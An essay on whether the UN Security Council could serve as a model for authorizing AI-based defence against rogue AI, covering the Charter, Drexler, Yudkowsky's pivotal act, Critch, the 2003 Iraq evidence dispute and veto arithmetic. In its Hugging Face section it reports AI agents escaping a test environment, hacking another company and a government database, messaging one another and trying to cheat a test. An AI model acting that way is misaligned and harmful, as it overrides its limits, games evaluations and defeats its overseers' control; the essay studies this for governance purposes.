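# The UN Security Council as a model for authorizing AI-based defence

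## The Security Council and the idea of defending the world with AI

The United Nations Security Council is the UN body that deals with war and threats of war. It has fifteen members. Five (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) are permanent, and the General Assembly, in which every UN member has a vote, elects the other ten for two-year terms. Unlike any other international body, the Council can impose sanctions and authorize military force, and its decisions bind every UN member, which means nearly every state in the world.

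Some writers on AI safety propose that very capable AI systems should help defend the world against rogue AI, meaning any AI system that acts against the instructions of those responsible for it and resists attempts to stop it. Part of that defence would take place on computers owned by others, often in another country, and somebody would have to authorize it. The Security Council already authorizes military action and embargoes, so it is a natural model to consider, though it is far from obvious how much of that model would work for AI.

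### Collective security

The states that founded the UN in 1945 drew on the idea of collective security, in which all members promise to act together against any state, including a member, that breaks the peace. The legal scholars Tsagourias and White, in *Collective Security*, stress that members also need an agreed way to carry out the promise. On their definition, "common action, on the basis of prescribed rules and methods" guarantees the safety of each member and of the whole group.

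The words "members included" distinguish collective security from an alliance, which is directed at outside threats. *Indivisible Security and Collective Security Concepts*, an article on Russia's relations with the West, uses the term "collective defence" for bodies such as NATO and the Warsaw Pact, whose members rule out war among themselves and treat an attack on one as an attack on all. Both kinds of association are very old. Tsagourias and White describe the Delian League, an alliance in which Athens commanded the common forces and enforced the rules. They also describe the Delphic Amphictyony, a religious association of Greek peoples whose members swore not to destroy one another's cities and to take revenge on any member that broke the oath. Athens and Thebes held permanent votes on its common council.

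A balance of power does not require states to make a common promise. The eighteenth-century jurist Emer de Vattel described it as a situation in which no single ruler can dominate the others and dictate to them. Weaker states maintain it by allying against any state that grows too strong, and they may change allies as the threat changes.

The difference matters a good deal for AI, because a rogue AI could come from any country with enough computing power, including a leading member of the body meant to guard against it. An alliance has no procedure for a threat from one of its own members. A balance of power restrains governments by confronting them with a coalition, but it is hard to see how a coalition would restrain a program that its own government no longer controls.

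People have mocked collective security for about as long as others have advocated it. In 1713 the Abbé de Saint-Pierre proposed a union of European states with a senate to enforce the peace, and Frederick the Great later remarked that "all that is lacking is the consent of Europe and a few similar trifles". The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, tried the idea between the world wars and failed to deter Germany, Italy or Japan. In *‘Collective Security’ Is on Life Support*, the political scientist Stephen Walt (2025) doubts that the strict version has ever existed, writing that "it was never alive". He argues that it requires states to recognize an aggressor easily and agree on who it is, and requires the major powers to take on a strong opponent even where their own interests are not at stake, although some of them will always prefer to let others do the work.

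Historians of the Council mostly agree that it falls short of the ideal of collective security. Roberts and Zaum (2009), in *Selective Security*, argue that the Council is necessarily selective and cannot deal with every threat. *The United Nations Security Council and War* (2010) says more bluntly that the Council was never equipped to be the centre of a comprehensive system. Anyone who borrows from the Council is therefore borrowing from a partial version of collective security that gives five states special rights.

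### The rules in the Charter

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, the organization's founding treaty, bans states from threatening or using force against one another. The exceptions that matter here are the Security Council's powers and the right of self-defence.

Under Article 24, the member states give the Council "primary responsibility" for international peace and security to ensure "prompt and effective action", and they agree that it acts on their behalf. In Article 25, they agree to carry out its decisions.

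Chapter VII contains the Council's coercive powers. Before using them, the Council must determine under Article 39 that there is a "threat to the peace, breach of the peace, or act of aggression". The Charter doesn't define these terms. Article 41 then allows measures short of armed force. The drafters had trade embargoes in mind, but their list also includes cutting "postal, telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication", so an order to disconnect a country's data centres from the outside world would fit the 1945 text fairly well. Article 42 allows action by "air, sea, or land forces", and the Council can take it without trying sanctions first if it considers them inadequate. Article 2(7) normally keeps the UN out of a state's domestic affairs, but makes an exception for enforcement under Chapter VII.

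Article 51 allows a state to defend itself, alone or with others, if an armed attack occurs. The state must immediately report its actions to the Council, and the right lasts until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace.

A substantive decision by the Security Council needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any permanent member can block it by voting against it, a power known as the veto.

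### Drexler's well-prepared world

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, set out one version of AI-based defence while at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that AI of superhuman ability could consist of AI services, which are highly capable systems built for bounded tasks and directed by people, rather than a single agent with long-term aims of its own. In a talk of the same name, Drexler (2018) gave his favourite example, an AI translator that knows everything about chemistry, history and human motives but uses that knowledge only to translate text.

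One chapter of the 2019 report applies this to security and argues that a well-prepared world, already defended by strong AI services, need not fall to superintelligent agents that turn against it. The argument depends on the possibility that highly capable services will exist before anyone builds a dangerous agent of the same level. People could then put enormous resources into using those services to prepare, while no such agent yet exists to oppose them.

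Drexler supports this with a point about the word "superpower". The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) shaped much of the debate, wrote of AI systems with superpowers in fields such as hacking or strategy. By his definition, an agent has a superpower only if its ability substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilization combined. The same agent, though still very capable, would therefore have no superpower in a world whose defenders had comparable abilities and far more resources.

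The preparation has four parts:

1. Before any threat appears, AI systems compete to design attacks and defences. The simulations give the attackers the benefit of the doubt on what kinds of attack are possible and give the defenders a large advantage in resources, so that the exercise shows what it would take to win with a wide margin.
2. Defenders deploy the resulting security services in advance, with more computing power and equipment than they expect to need.
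3. They watch the physical world closely enough to put a reliable upper limit on what any untrusted actor could do.
4. They use physical measures to block threats. Crude measures might mean harsh intervention or tight limits on everyone's resources. Drexler expects better-designed ones to be milder.

He acknowledges that this is a sketch, and it depends on some large assumptions. The services have to come first, and responsible people have to hold them. Defence has to be able to beat attack, given enough preparation. If whoever strikes first wins, spreading powerful services widely makes matters worse. The sketch also assumes that no state gets so far ahead that nobody else can restrain it.

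Speed is another weak point. People who direct a set of bounded services take longer to decide than a single agent that plans and acts. In his talk, Drexler pictured leaders choosing among options drawn up by AI planners, and thought there would be time for this because strategy unfolds slowly. That seems right for a war or an arms build-up, but much less so for software that can copy itself across the world in minutes, unless the leaders have made most of their choices beforehand.

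Drexler revisited the report in 2023, after large language models such as GPT-4 had appeared. He thought its picture of AI as services had held up quite well. But he conceded that general agents now looked easier to build than he had supposed, and that developers would probably build them even though services made them less valuable. He also expected the main threat to come from people, through irresponsibility, hunger for power or malice. He did not update the 2019 chapter on defence. His concession about agents weakens its argument, because defenders would have less time to prepare unopposed if agents are easier to build.

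### The pivotal act

Others doubt that the world would get any such period. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, thinks safety requires a "pivotal act", one decisive step that prevents anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. Yudkowsky (2022) argues in *AGI Ruin* roughly that, because the chips that AI runs on are everywhere and the methods keep improving, five more actors will be able to destroy the world within about two years of the first. If the leading powers all hold back, they only delay this. A careful group that builds a system too weak to be dangerous does nothing to stop a careless group from building a stronger one some months later. He concludes that somebody with a powerful AI has to use it to do something very large.

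Yudkowsky's stock example of such an act is to "burn all GPUs", the graphics processors used for AI. He says he doesn't advocate this, and intends it as a slight overestimate of the power the real act would need. He denies that any gentler version exists. He thinks an AI strong enough to stop every other project is also strong enough to kill everybody, and that people could run it safely only in the way they run a nuclear reactor safely, by keeping active control of it.

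Yudkowsky and Drexler disagree mainly about what a defence must achieve. Yudkowsky wants to stop dangerous AI from coming into existence, because he expects nobody will get a second chance. Drexler expects some dangerous agents to exist and wants the world to be able to contain them. Containment requires less of any single system, but it has to keep working indefinitely.

Two months before Yudkowsky's essay, the AI researcher Andrew Critch argued against the whole plan in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (Critch, 2022). He accepts that advanced AI could cause human extinction and that a careless project could be the cause. But he denies that the first company with a safe system should therefore shut the others down by force, whether by hacking their computers, wrecking their hardware or threatening to do so. He argues partly that the intention does harm long before anyone acts on it. A company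 with such a plan has to hire people willing to be hostile towards the rest of the world. Other institutions stop trusting it, and its own staff start to distrust one another. Rivals fear for their property and even their safety, and race harder. Once the company has the powerful system, it feels pressure to use it quickly, before a competitor can defend itself.

He also finds a gap in the logic. Well before a company reaches very advanced AI, it will have startling things to show influential outsiders who had not believed them possible. Those outsiders can then help to regulate, so the company does not need to do everything itself at the last minute.

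Critch thinks humanity should develop tools to destroy AI hardware quickly, such as non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse weapons, for use against an AI that has escaped onto the internet or a state that is building AI recklessly. But he objects to AI developers planning and building these tools. In a sequel that June, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch (2022) proposed that many people and institutions should bring about the change of course through many separate acts. He grants that this requires more coordination, but argues that it involves less extreme risk-taking.

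Critch says "humanity" would be in charge, but humanity is not an institution. Drexler asks for "impartial" security services and says he leaves aside the legal and constitutional questions behind that word. He rules out handing control to one AI agent with the right values, because he thinks people could not agree on the values and powerful states would move to stop it. Yudkowsky's essay doesn't discuss who would have authority.

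A commenter on Critch's first essay raised this problem. People who talk about pivotal acts, the commenter wrote, picture a world in which most organizations are not worried about AI, so telling these people that this is the UN's job doesn't help if they have no way of making the UN care. Both camps would prefer a legitimate institution to a private company. Their main disagreement seems to be about whether an institution could act in time, and the Council's history is better evidence on that than anyone's intuition.

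### Four kinds of defensive action

AI-based defensive action is the use of AI to find, block or disable a dangerous AI system. Such actions range widely, and most of the legal problems are at one end of the range.

| Action | Example | Does it need outside authorization? |
|---|---|---|
| Hardening one's own systems | An AI service finds and repairs flaws in a state's power-grid software | No |
| Monitoring | An AI service watches network traffic for signs of self-copying software | Not on one's own networks; yes for inspections inside another state |
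| Disabling software on foreign machines | An AI service enters rented servers abroad and deletes a rogue program | Yes |
| Physical force against data centres | A missile strike, or an electromagnetic pulse that destroys the chips | Yes |

Hardening software deserves more attention in these debates because it requires no one's permission. Drexler points out that some working operating systems already have mathematical proofs of certain security properties. As more of the world's software reaches that standard, people will less often have to ask permission to enter foreign machines.

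Monitoring is difficult because it has to be intrusive to be useful. Drexler's upper limit on what untrusted actors can do would require knowing what is inside their buildings, and outside observers can learn only part of that. States already spy on one another without permission and would no doubt do so here, but a spy's findings are hard to show to other governments. Inspections that other governments will believe require the host state's consent, or an order from a body the host state has agreed to obey.

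The law is clear on physical force, which Article 2(4) forbids unless the Council authorizes it, the target state consents or the attacking state can claim self-defence.

The Charter is hardest to apply to disabling software abroad. Its drafters wrote about territorial integrity and about air, sea and land forces, terms that don't describe code that deletes a program. Lawyers disagree about when such an operation amounts to force. The Council could authorize it under Article 42 if it does, and otherwise Article 41 fits better because its list of measures is open-ended. Either way, the machine is in another state and subject to that state's law, and a foreign operator (the state, company or body that runs the AI system carrying out the action) has no general right to access it. AI services would also be most useful for this kind of action, because it is fast, precise and unlikely to kill anyone.

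### An invented case

Suppose that an AI agent has escaped its developer's control and begun to copy itself. It ignores instructions to stop, and it pays for its computing with stolen money. Its copies now run on rented servers in four states, A, B, C and D. A and B are permanent members of the Security Council, and the company that developed the agent is headquartered in A. Nobody has died, and nobody knows what the agent is for or whether it is still under anyone's influence.

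A company in a fifth state operates an AI service that could find and disable every copy within an hour. The service would have to enter machines in all four states without waiting for the owners' permission. Leaving one state out would largely defeat the purpose, because a surviving copy could rent new servers and start again.

Hardening would protect other people's computers but leave the agent running. Monitoring would show where it was. No sane government would bomb data centres in two permanent members' territory over stolen server time. The remaining option is to disable the copies where they run, for which the operator needs either permission from four governments or a decision by the Council.

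Any of the governments might have reasons to hesitate. A service able to delete one program from a server could perhaps read or alter others, and B has only the operator's word that it would not. A might prefer to let its own company deal with the problem quietly. If the matter went to the Council, either government could block it. Before the Council could use Chapter VII, it would have to determine under Article 39 that the agent threatened the peace, and the developer and the company offering to do the job would hold most of the evidence.

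## Establishing that a threat exists

Any UN member can bring a danger to the Security Council under Article 35 of the Charter, as can the Secretary-General under Article 99 and the General Assembly under Article 11. The Council can also investigate a situation itself under Article 34. In practice its members rely on reports from the UN Secretariat and peacekeeping missions, on small panels of experts who monitor sanctions, and above all on what their own governments know. Diplomats then negotiate the text of a resolution. If they agree that there is a threat to the peace, the finding is usually one sentence near the top, starting with the word "Determining".

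Sanctions and force depend on that Article 39 finding, but the Charter sets no standard of proof for it, and no court routinely checks the result. In 1995, in the war crimes case against the Bosnian Serb Duško Tadić, the judges of a UN tribunal held that the Council's discretion has limits, but they called a threat to the peace "more of a political concept" than an act of aggression is.

### From invasions to epidemics

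The drafters of 1945 expected Article 39 to deal with one state attacking another, as Al-Jbori (2026) notes in *Is there a credibility gap at the heart of the UN Charter?* The Council has since applied it much more broadly. In 1966 it found a threat to the peace in Southern Rhodesia, where a white-minority government had declared independence from Britain. In 1992 it found that the human suffering caused by Somalia's civil war was a threat to the peace, and after the attacks of 11 September 2001 it found that any act of international terrorism was one too.

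The most useful precedent for AI is the Council's response to the Ebola outbreak in West Africa. On 18 September 2014 the Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 2177 (2014)*, which determined that the "unprecedented extent" of the outbreak was a threat to international peace and security (UN Security Council, 2014). The Council reasoned that Ebola was undermining the stability of Liberia, Guinea and Sierra Leone, and that civil unrest might follow if the outbreak was not contained. No state had sent the virus, and the Council blamed nobody for it. The same reasoning would fairly easily cover a self-copying program that nobody ordered to spread.

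The precedent offers weaker support for coercive action, because the Council did not invoke Chapter VII in 2014. It asked governments to lift travel restrictions and send medical help, and few had reason to resist.

The Council could also rely on the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, for the facts. The WHO had been tracking cases since March and had declared an international emergency on 8 August, so the Council's members didn't need to argue about whether there was an outbreak or where it was. By early December, according to The Global Observatory, the WHO had counted more than 17,000 cases and 6,000 deaths. Many people later criticized the agency for taking five months to declare the emergency, and a technical body that slow would be of little use against a software threat.

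Al-Jbori's main complaint is that because "threat" is undefined, the decision depends on the interests of the five states with a veto. This mattered little with Ebola, because no government had an interest in protecting the virus. An AI system has a developer, investors and a home government, all of which may prefer not to call the problem a threat.

### Iraq's weapons in 2003

The Council has no intelligence service of its own to settle disputed facts. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States presented the Council with intelligence that Iraq was hiding weapons of mass destruction, and the central claims turned out to be false.

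In November 2002 the Council gave Iraq a final opportunity to show that it had given up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes, and sent inspectors with the right to go anywhere without notice. The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), led by the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, covered chemical and biological weapons and missiles. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), led by Mohamed ElBaradei, covered nuclear work.

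On 5 February 2003 Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, presented the American evidence to the Council. He played intercepted conversations, showed satellite photographs, described what informants had said, and assured the members that solid sources supported every statement. Blix and ElBaradei gave their own reports on 14 February and 7 March. After the invasion the Iraq Survey Group, a US-led team, searched the country and published its main findings in 2004.

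| Subject | What the United States said | What the inspectors reported | What the Survey Group found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium tubes | Most US experts thought Iraq wanted them to enrich uranium | The IAEA found no evidence of any use except rockets | Rockets were the best explanation |
| Uranium from Africa | President Bush said in January that Iraq had sought it; Powell left it out | The IAEA found that the documents about a deal with Niger were fakes | No evidence that Iraq sought uranium abroad after 1991 |
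| Mobile biological weapons factories | Iraq had at least seven | UNMOVIC found food-testing laboratories and workshops, and nothing illegal | No such factories |
| Chemical weapons | A stockpile of 100 to 500 tons of agent | Iraq had not accounted for large quantities, which might or might not exist | Iraq had destroyed its stockpile in 1991; only scattered old munitions remained |
| Missiles | Some exceeded the permitted range of 150 kilometres | UNMOVIC agreed, and Iraq began destroying them in March | Iraq had built missiles beyond the limit |

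The same satellite images could support opposite conclusions. Powell showed two images of a munitions site and argued that Iraq had cleared it just before an inspection. Blix replied that the images were taken several weeks apart and that the activity could just as easily have been routine. The claim about mobile factories rested mostly on one Iraqi informant, code-named Curveball, whom German intelligence would not let American officers question. The other members of the Council could not test his story. In 2005 a presidential commission concluded that US intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons.

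The inspectors came much closer to the truth with far fewer resources, mainly because they could visit sites in person. But they could not prove that something didn't exist, and Blix told the Council on 7 March that the remaining work would take months. IAEA inspectors had also missed a secret nuclear weapons programme in Iraq before the Gulf War of 1991, despite visiting regularly, so American scepticism was not simply bad faith.

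The United States, Britain and Spain withdrew their draft resolution opening the way to war because they couldn't find enough support for it. The independent inspectors' reports probably made it easier for undecided members to refuse. The invasion began on 20 March anyway, with a legal justification based on older resolutions.

### The Hugging Face incident

AI has no equivalent of those inspectors. A case in the summer of 2026 gives some idea of how the facts come out without them. OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could hack. AI agents running on these models, chiefly an unreleased research model, left their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told the agents to attack another company, and OpenAI later concluded that they were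 mostly trying to cheat on the test by finding the answers.

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to notice the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that its AI-assisted monitoring had detected an intrusion by an autonomous agent system. The company had a log of more than 17,000 events and used AI tools to reconstruct the attack in hours rather than days. But it couldn't tell whose agents they were, or whether they ran on a commercial model or one that anyone could download. It reported the attack to law enforcement.

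OpenAI had the other half of the evidence. The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July, according to a timeline in Fortune (2026). *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that the company's employees did not know about it for several days. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert on 19 July led the company to the agents, which by then had turned to its internal network. OpenAI linked them to the Hugging Face incident on 20 July and said so publicly the next day, twelve days after the attack began.

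Earlier, in late May, a team at OpenAI had seen agents reaching the internet and leaving messages for one another, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand how much this behaviour mattered. In *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reports that the company let the evaluation continue after the first signs.

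Outsiders then had to ask for the evidence. On 24 July, when executives at other AI companies were calling for details, OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date (Fortune, 2026). The report appeared on 26 August, together with an outside investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, titled *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days on OpenAI's premises for the investigation. OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, Fortune (2026) reported, and it could redact what they published. METR stated that it had marked any redaction important to its conclusions.

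Even within those limits, the outsiders found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face directly, where earlier accounts had suggested one or two, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The public learned this almost seven weeks after the attack started.

More cases emerged as people looked for them. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had been involved in an earlier incident in May, and Anthropic, a rival developer, reported four cases in which its models had reached outside systems during similar tests (Stanciuc, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, 2026). On 23 September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics (New York University's Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the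 Security Council*, 2026).

This was a fairly easy case because the developer, OpenAI, could shut the agents down, had the records and chose to publish. If OpenAI had kept quiet, Hugging Face might have gone a long time without identifying the culprit, despite having an excellent log.

### The UN's scientific panel

The incident reached the UN through the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly set up in August 2025. Its 40 members come from all regions and serve as individuals, and UN officials don't review or approve their findings. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the Panel. It published its first thematic brief, on the Hugging Face incident, on 21 September 2026, about two months after OpenAI started shutting the agents down. Two days later, the Council held a briefing on the dangers of advanced AI.

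*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release from the Panel, defines loss of control as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system. The Panel finds that a real system had a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it to do so. It also suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, since a failure in one place could spread across borders.

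The Panel, however, assesses existing evidence rather than carrying out inspections. This brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, drew on the two companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and other research. The Panel offers options but makes no recommendations. Its mandate excludes military AI, so it would not cover a rogue system from a defence ministry. It works for the General Assembly and a separate dialogue on AI governance, and the Council has no regular way to ask it a question.

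Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the Panel got this case wrong by treating a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery. They also object that the Panel's own workings are opaque. The two sides disagree less than the title suggests, because the Panel also says the immediate lesson is that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked, though it considers the agents' goals and their concealment more worrying.

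Their disagreement would matter a great deal in the Council, because a negligent company is normally a matter for its own country's courts and regulators, while a system that nobody can reliably control looks more like a threat to the peace. A government that wanted to keep the Council out would describe the incident as negligence, and in the Hugging Face case it could have cited respectable experts.

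### What the Council lacks

Two research groups that follow the Council concluded in 2026 that it was not ready for new technology. In March, Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* judged it "not yet wired for purpose". In September, the Center on International Cooperation's *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict* called it "institutionally unwired" and pointed to five gaps. The Council has no structured access to technical expertise on AI, and its existing mechanisms struggle to establish responsibility. Its members have barely worked out what AI means for a finding under Article 39. The Council also doesn't consider AI consistently when it deals with particular countries, and it uses AI less than other parts of the UN do.

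The two groups propose slightly different remedies. Security Council Report wants an informal expert group on technology, peace and security, and a running record of language that members have already agreed on. The Center thinks a new formal subsidiary body would require a consensus that the permanent members lack, and proposes recurring briefings and better use of existing expert panels. It thinks the Council already has most of the tools it needs but lacks the political will to adapt them.

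That assessment is probably too generous. Briefings and an informal group would help ambassadors understand a report about an escaped agent, but somebody would still have to get access to the developer's records and produce the report, and neither proposal provides for that. States are also divided on the more basic question of whether the Council should have any role in AI governance, according to the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank.

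### Control, responsibility and spread

To make an Article 39 finding about a rogue AI, the Security Council would have to establish whether the system is out of control, who is responsible for it and how far it has spread. Each question needs different evidence, and an independent technical body could answer some of them much better than others.

To judge whether an AI system is out of control, experts with access to the developer's records could find out what instructions it had, whether it disobeyed them and whether anyone could still stop it. They could also ask the developer to shut it down and watch what happened. But control comes in degrees. OpenAI's agents broke their instructions and got back onto the internet after engineers had rebuilt the system the agents had been misusing, yet the company could end the test runs once it understood what was happening. The agents more or less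 meet the Panel's definition, since nobody was reliably constraining them. They are a borderline case under a stricter definition, which also requires a rogue system to resist being stopped. Experts can report these facts, but governments need to agree beforehand on how much loss of control is enough to count as a threat.

A government could also secretly direct an agent and claim that it had escaped. That government would probably hold the records that would expose the lie.

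**Who is responsible?** A technical body could often identify which model was involved and who ran it, but it could not settle who is legally responsible. Security Council Report explains that linking an operation to a device may not reveal who ordered it, and that holding a state responsible requires a clear connection, such as control, funding or at least knowing tolerance of what happens on its territory. Many governments also want strong evidence before they accuse anyone in public. Lawyers and politicians will argue about responsibility for months.

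The Council may not need to know who is responsible for a threat before it acts. In 2014 it found that Ebola was a threat without holding anyone responsible, and it could do the same for a program that was copying itself. A resolution limited to containment would also give the developer's home government somewhat less reason to object.

**How far has it spread?** This is the most factual of the three questions, so it best suits a technical body, but the first answer will often be wrong. The count of agents attacking Hugging Face rose from one or two to about 700 after a closer look at a single week. A self-copying agent would be harder to count, because it would keep moving while investigators gathered records from cloud companies in several countries. They could give only a minimum number and the time at which it was correct.

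Even a minimal independent check would be useful. In the invented case, the company offering to disable the agent also supplies the list of machines it wants to enter. If an independent body had checked that list, state B would not have to rely on the company's word alone when deciding whether to let a foreign service into its servers.

Establishing that a threat exists depends on access. METR, which has already documented 44 incidents of agents misbehaving, argues that outside investigators need to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. At the Council's September briefing, Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared reporting mechanism, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for rapid reporting, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting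 calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). These are modest requests, but without such measures investigators lose the first days to arguments about whether there is anything to investigate.

The inspectors in Iraq could enter buildings because the Council had ordered Iraq to let them in. A body meant to report before the Council votes can't wait for such an order. States would have to grant it a right of access to developers and cloud companies in advance, and it would need staff ready to use that right within hours.

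## The veto as a decision rule

Even if the Security Council had good evidence about an escaped AI agent, it would have to vote on a response, and the veto makes action difficult. Whether this is a fault depends on which does more harm, failing to stop a dangerous system or acting against one that posed no real threat.

### Nine votes and no objection

The nine-vote requirement and the veto both come from Article 27(3) of the Charter. The United Nations' *Voting System* page quotes the article, which requires the nine votes to include "the concurring votes of the permanent members". That wording seems to require all five to vote yes, and some early legal commentators read it that way.

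However, the Council soon began to let resolutions pass when a permanent member abstained. In April 1946 the Soviet delegate remarked that his vote against a resolution on Spain would block it, so he abstained instead. The Council treated the resolution as adopted. Sievers and Daws (2020) count dozens of similar later cases in *Voting on resolution 2504 (2020), on Syrian humanitarian access*.

When the Council asked the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, about South Africa's continued presence in Namibia, South Africa argued that the request was invalid because two permanent members had abstained on it. The Court rejected this argument in its advisory opinion, *Legal Consequences for States of the Continued Presence of South Africa* (1971). It found that the Council had consistently let resolutions pass despite such abstentions, and that a permanent member wishing to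 block one "has only to cast a negative vote".

In practice, a resolution passes if at least nine members vote for it and no permanent member votes against it. Sievers and Daws point out that it can pass with six members opposed, provided all six are elected members. It can also pass without any permanent member voting for it, as in December 1973, when ten members voted for a resolution on a Middle East peace conference, four permanent members abstained and China did not take part.

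Abstention softens the veto, because a member that holds one can decline to support a measure without blocking it. In the invented case, state A might not want to vote to let a foreign AI service into its data centres, or to be seen protecting a rogue agent. It could abstain and let the others decide.

A draft can also fail for lack of votes. *When countries defend self-determination while voting against it*, by Western Sahara Resource Watch, reports that on 30 October 2026 Russia vetoed an American draft to renew the UN mission in Western Sahara, although eleven members supported it. Russia's own proposal for a simple renewal then won too few votes. The mission ended after 35 years, according to Gaston's *Beyond the Veto*. If missions continued by default, this one would have lasted until the Council agreed to close it.

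The Security Council already makes procedural decisions by any nine of its fifteen votes, and no member can veto them, as Security Council Report's *Procedural Vote* (2024) explains. The Council can't use this rule to impose sanctions or authorize force.

### The duty to abstain

Article 27(3) also contains an exception to the veto. A member that is a party to a dispute must abstain, but only on decisions under Chapter VI, which covers the peaceful settlement of disputes, and Article 52(3), which covers the settlement of local disputes through regional bodies. The duty to abstain does not apply to Chapter VII decisions, as Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2014) makes clear. If A and another state were in dispute over the escaped agent, A would have to abstain on a resolution recommending mediation but could still veto an order to disable the agent.

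Even under Chapter VI, the duty to abstain is hard to trigger. The International Court of Justice held in the Namibia opinion that the Council must first determine that a dispute exists and that particular members are parties to it. Namibia had been on the agenda as a "situation", and nobody had asked the Council to treat it as a dispute. A program copying itself across four countries would probably be treated as a situation too, at least until two governments blamed each other for it.

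Members have mostly ignored the duty not to vote on disputes to which they are a party. India and Pakistan observed it in the early 1950s when the Council voted on the conflict between them. The last member to cite it as a reason for not voting was Argentina in 1960, after Israel had taken the Nazi fugitive Adolf Eichmann from Argentine territory. When Russia vetoed a draft on its planned referendum in Crimea in 2014, no Council member mentioned the duty. Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) suggests that the other permanent members may have said nothing to protect their own right to vote in future disputes.

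Some lawyers and smaller states want to revive the rule that parties to a dispute must abstain from voting. Kato (2025), in *Revitalizing the obligatory abstention rule in the UN Security Council*, argues that the rule is still legally valid and that a draft resolution could itself show who the parties are. On 27 March 2026, Liechtenstein and 13 other states circulated a draft General Assembly resolution defining "party to a dispute" (Security Council Report, *In Hindsight*, 2026). In July, Liechtenstein's ambassador was still asking states to apply the rule, warning that settlement suffers when a state seems to act as "judge in its own case" (Wenaweser, *Security Council open debate on peaceful settlement of disputes*, 2026).

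Whether a state has a duty to abstain also depends on how much involvement makes it a party to the dispute. In *The Judge Who Armed the War*, Bhattacharjee (2026) argues that Russia should have abstained on a draft resolution on Sudan, which it vetoed while the other fourteen members voted in favour. In her view, the draft fell under Chapter VI because it only urged and recommended action, and Russia was a party because of its involvement in the war. On a similarly broad reading, a government with close ties to an AI developer might be a party to a dispute about that developer's agent.

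For AI, reviving the duty to abstain would help most with investigation. Article 34, which lets the Council investigate, is in Chapter VI, so the duty might stop A from vetoing an inquiry into its own company's records, though A could still veto enforcement.

### Counting the combinations

If every member votes yes or no, the fifteen members can vote in 2^15, or 32,768, combinations. A resolution passes only if all five permanent members and at least four of the ten elected members vote yes. The elected members can vote in 1,024 ways, and in 176 of those fewer than four vote yes. That leaves 848 combinations that pass, or 2.6% of the total. Under a nine-of-fifteen rule with no veto, 9,949 would pass, or 30.4%.

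These percentages treat each vote as a coin toss, so they measure how demanding the rule is without regard to members' opinions. They are not forecasts, because real votes are not random.

Allowing abstention greatly reduces the share of nine-vote combinations that the veto stops. If each member can vote yes, vote no or abstain, a plain nine-vote rule passes 3.1% of the possible combinations and the Council's rule passes 1.0%, so the veto stops about two-thirds of the combinations with at least nine yes votes. When members can only vote yes or no, it stops more than nine-tenths of them.

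In *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954), the game theorists Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a way to calculate how much power a voting rule gives each member, using only the rule itself. In their index, the members join a coalition in favour of a proposal one at a time, in random order. The member whose arrival first gives the coalition enough votes to win is pivotal, and each member's power is the share of all possible orders in which that member is pivotal.

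An elected member is pivotal only if all five permanent members and exactly three of the other nine elected members have already joined. There are 84 ways to choose those three. The eight members who came earlier can be in any of 8! orders (8 × 7 × 6 and so on down to 1), and the six still to come can be in any of 6! orders. The total number of orders is 15!, so an elected member's index is:

84 × 8! × 6! / 15! ≈ 0.0019

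On the Shapley-Shubik index, which measures each member's share of total voting power, the Security Council's ten elected members together have about 0.019. The five permanent members share the remaining 0.981 equally, so each has about 0.196, or 105 times as much as an elected member. Without the veto, under a plain nine-of-fifteen rule, every member would have one-fifteenth, or 0.067.

The Charter amendment that enlarged the Council in 1965 made little difference to the elected members' power. Before it, the Council had six elected members and a decision needed seven votes. On the same calculation, the elected members together then held 1.3% of the power. Four more seats raised their share to 1.9%.

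But the ratio of 105 to 1 depends heavily on the method. The Banzhaf index, a rival measure, counts the winning combinations of votes in which a given member could defeat the proposal by switching from yes to no. A permanent member can do so in all 848 and an elected member in 84, so permanent members are only about ten times as powerful by this measure. Permanent members dominate on both indices, but relying on either exact ratio would be unwise.

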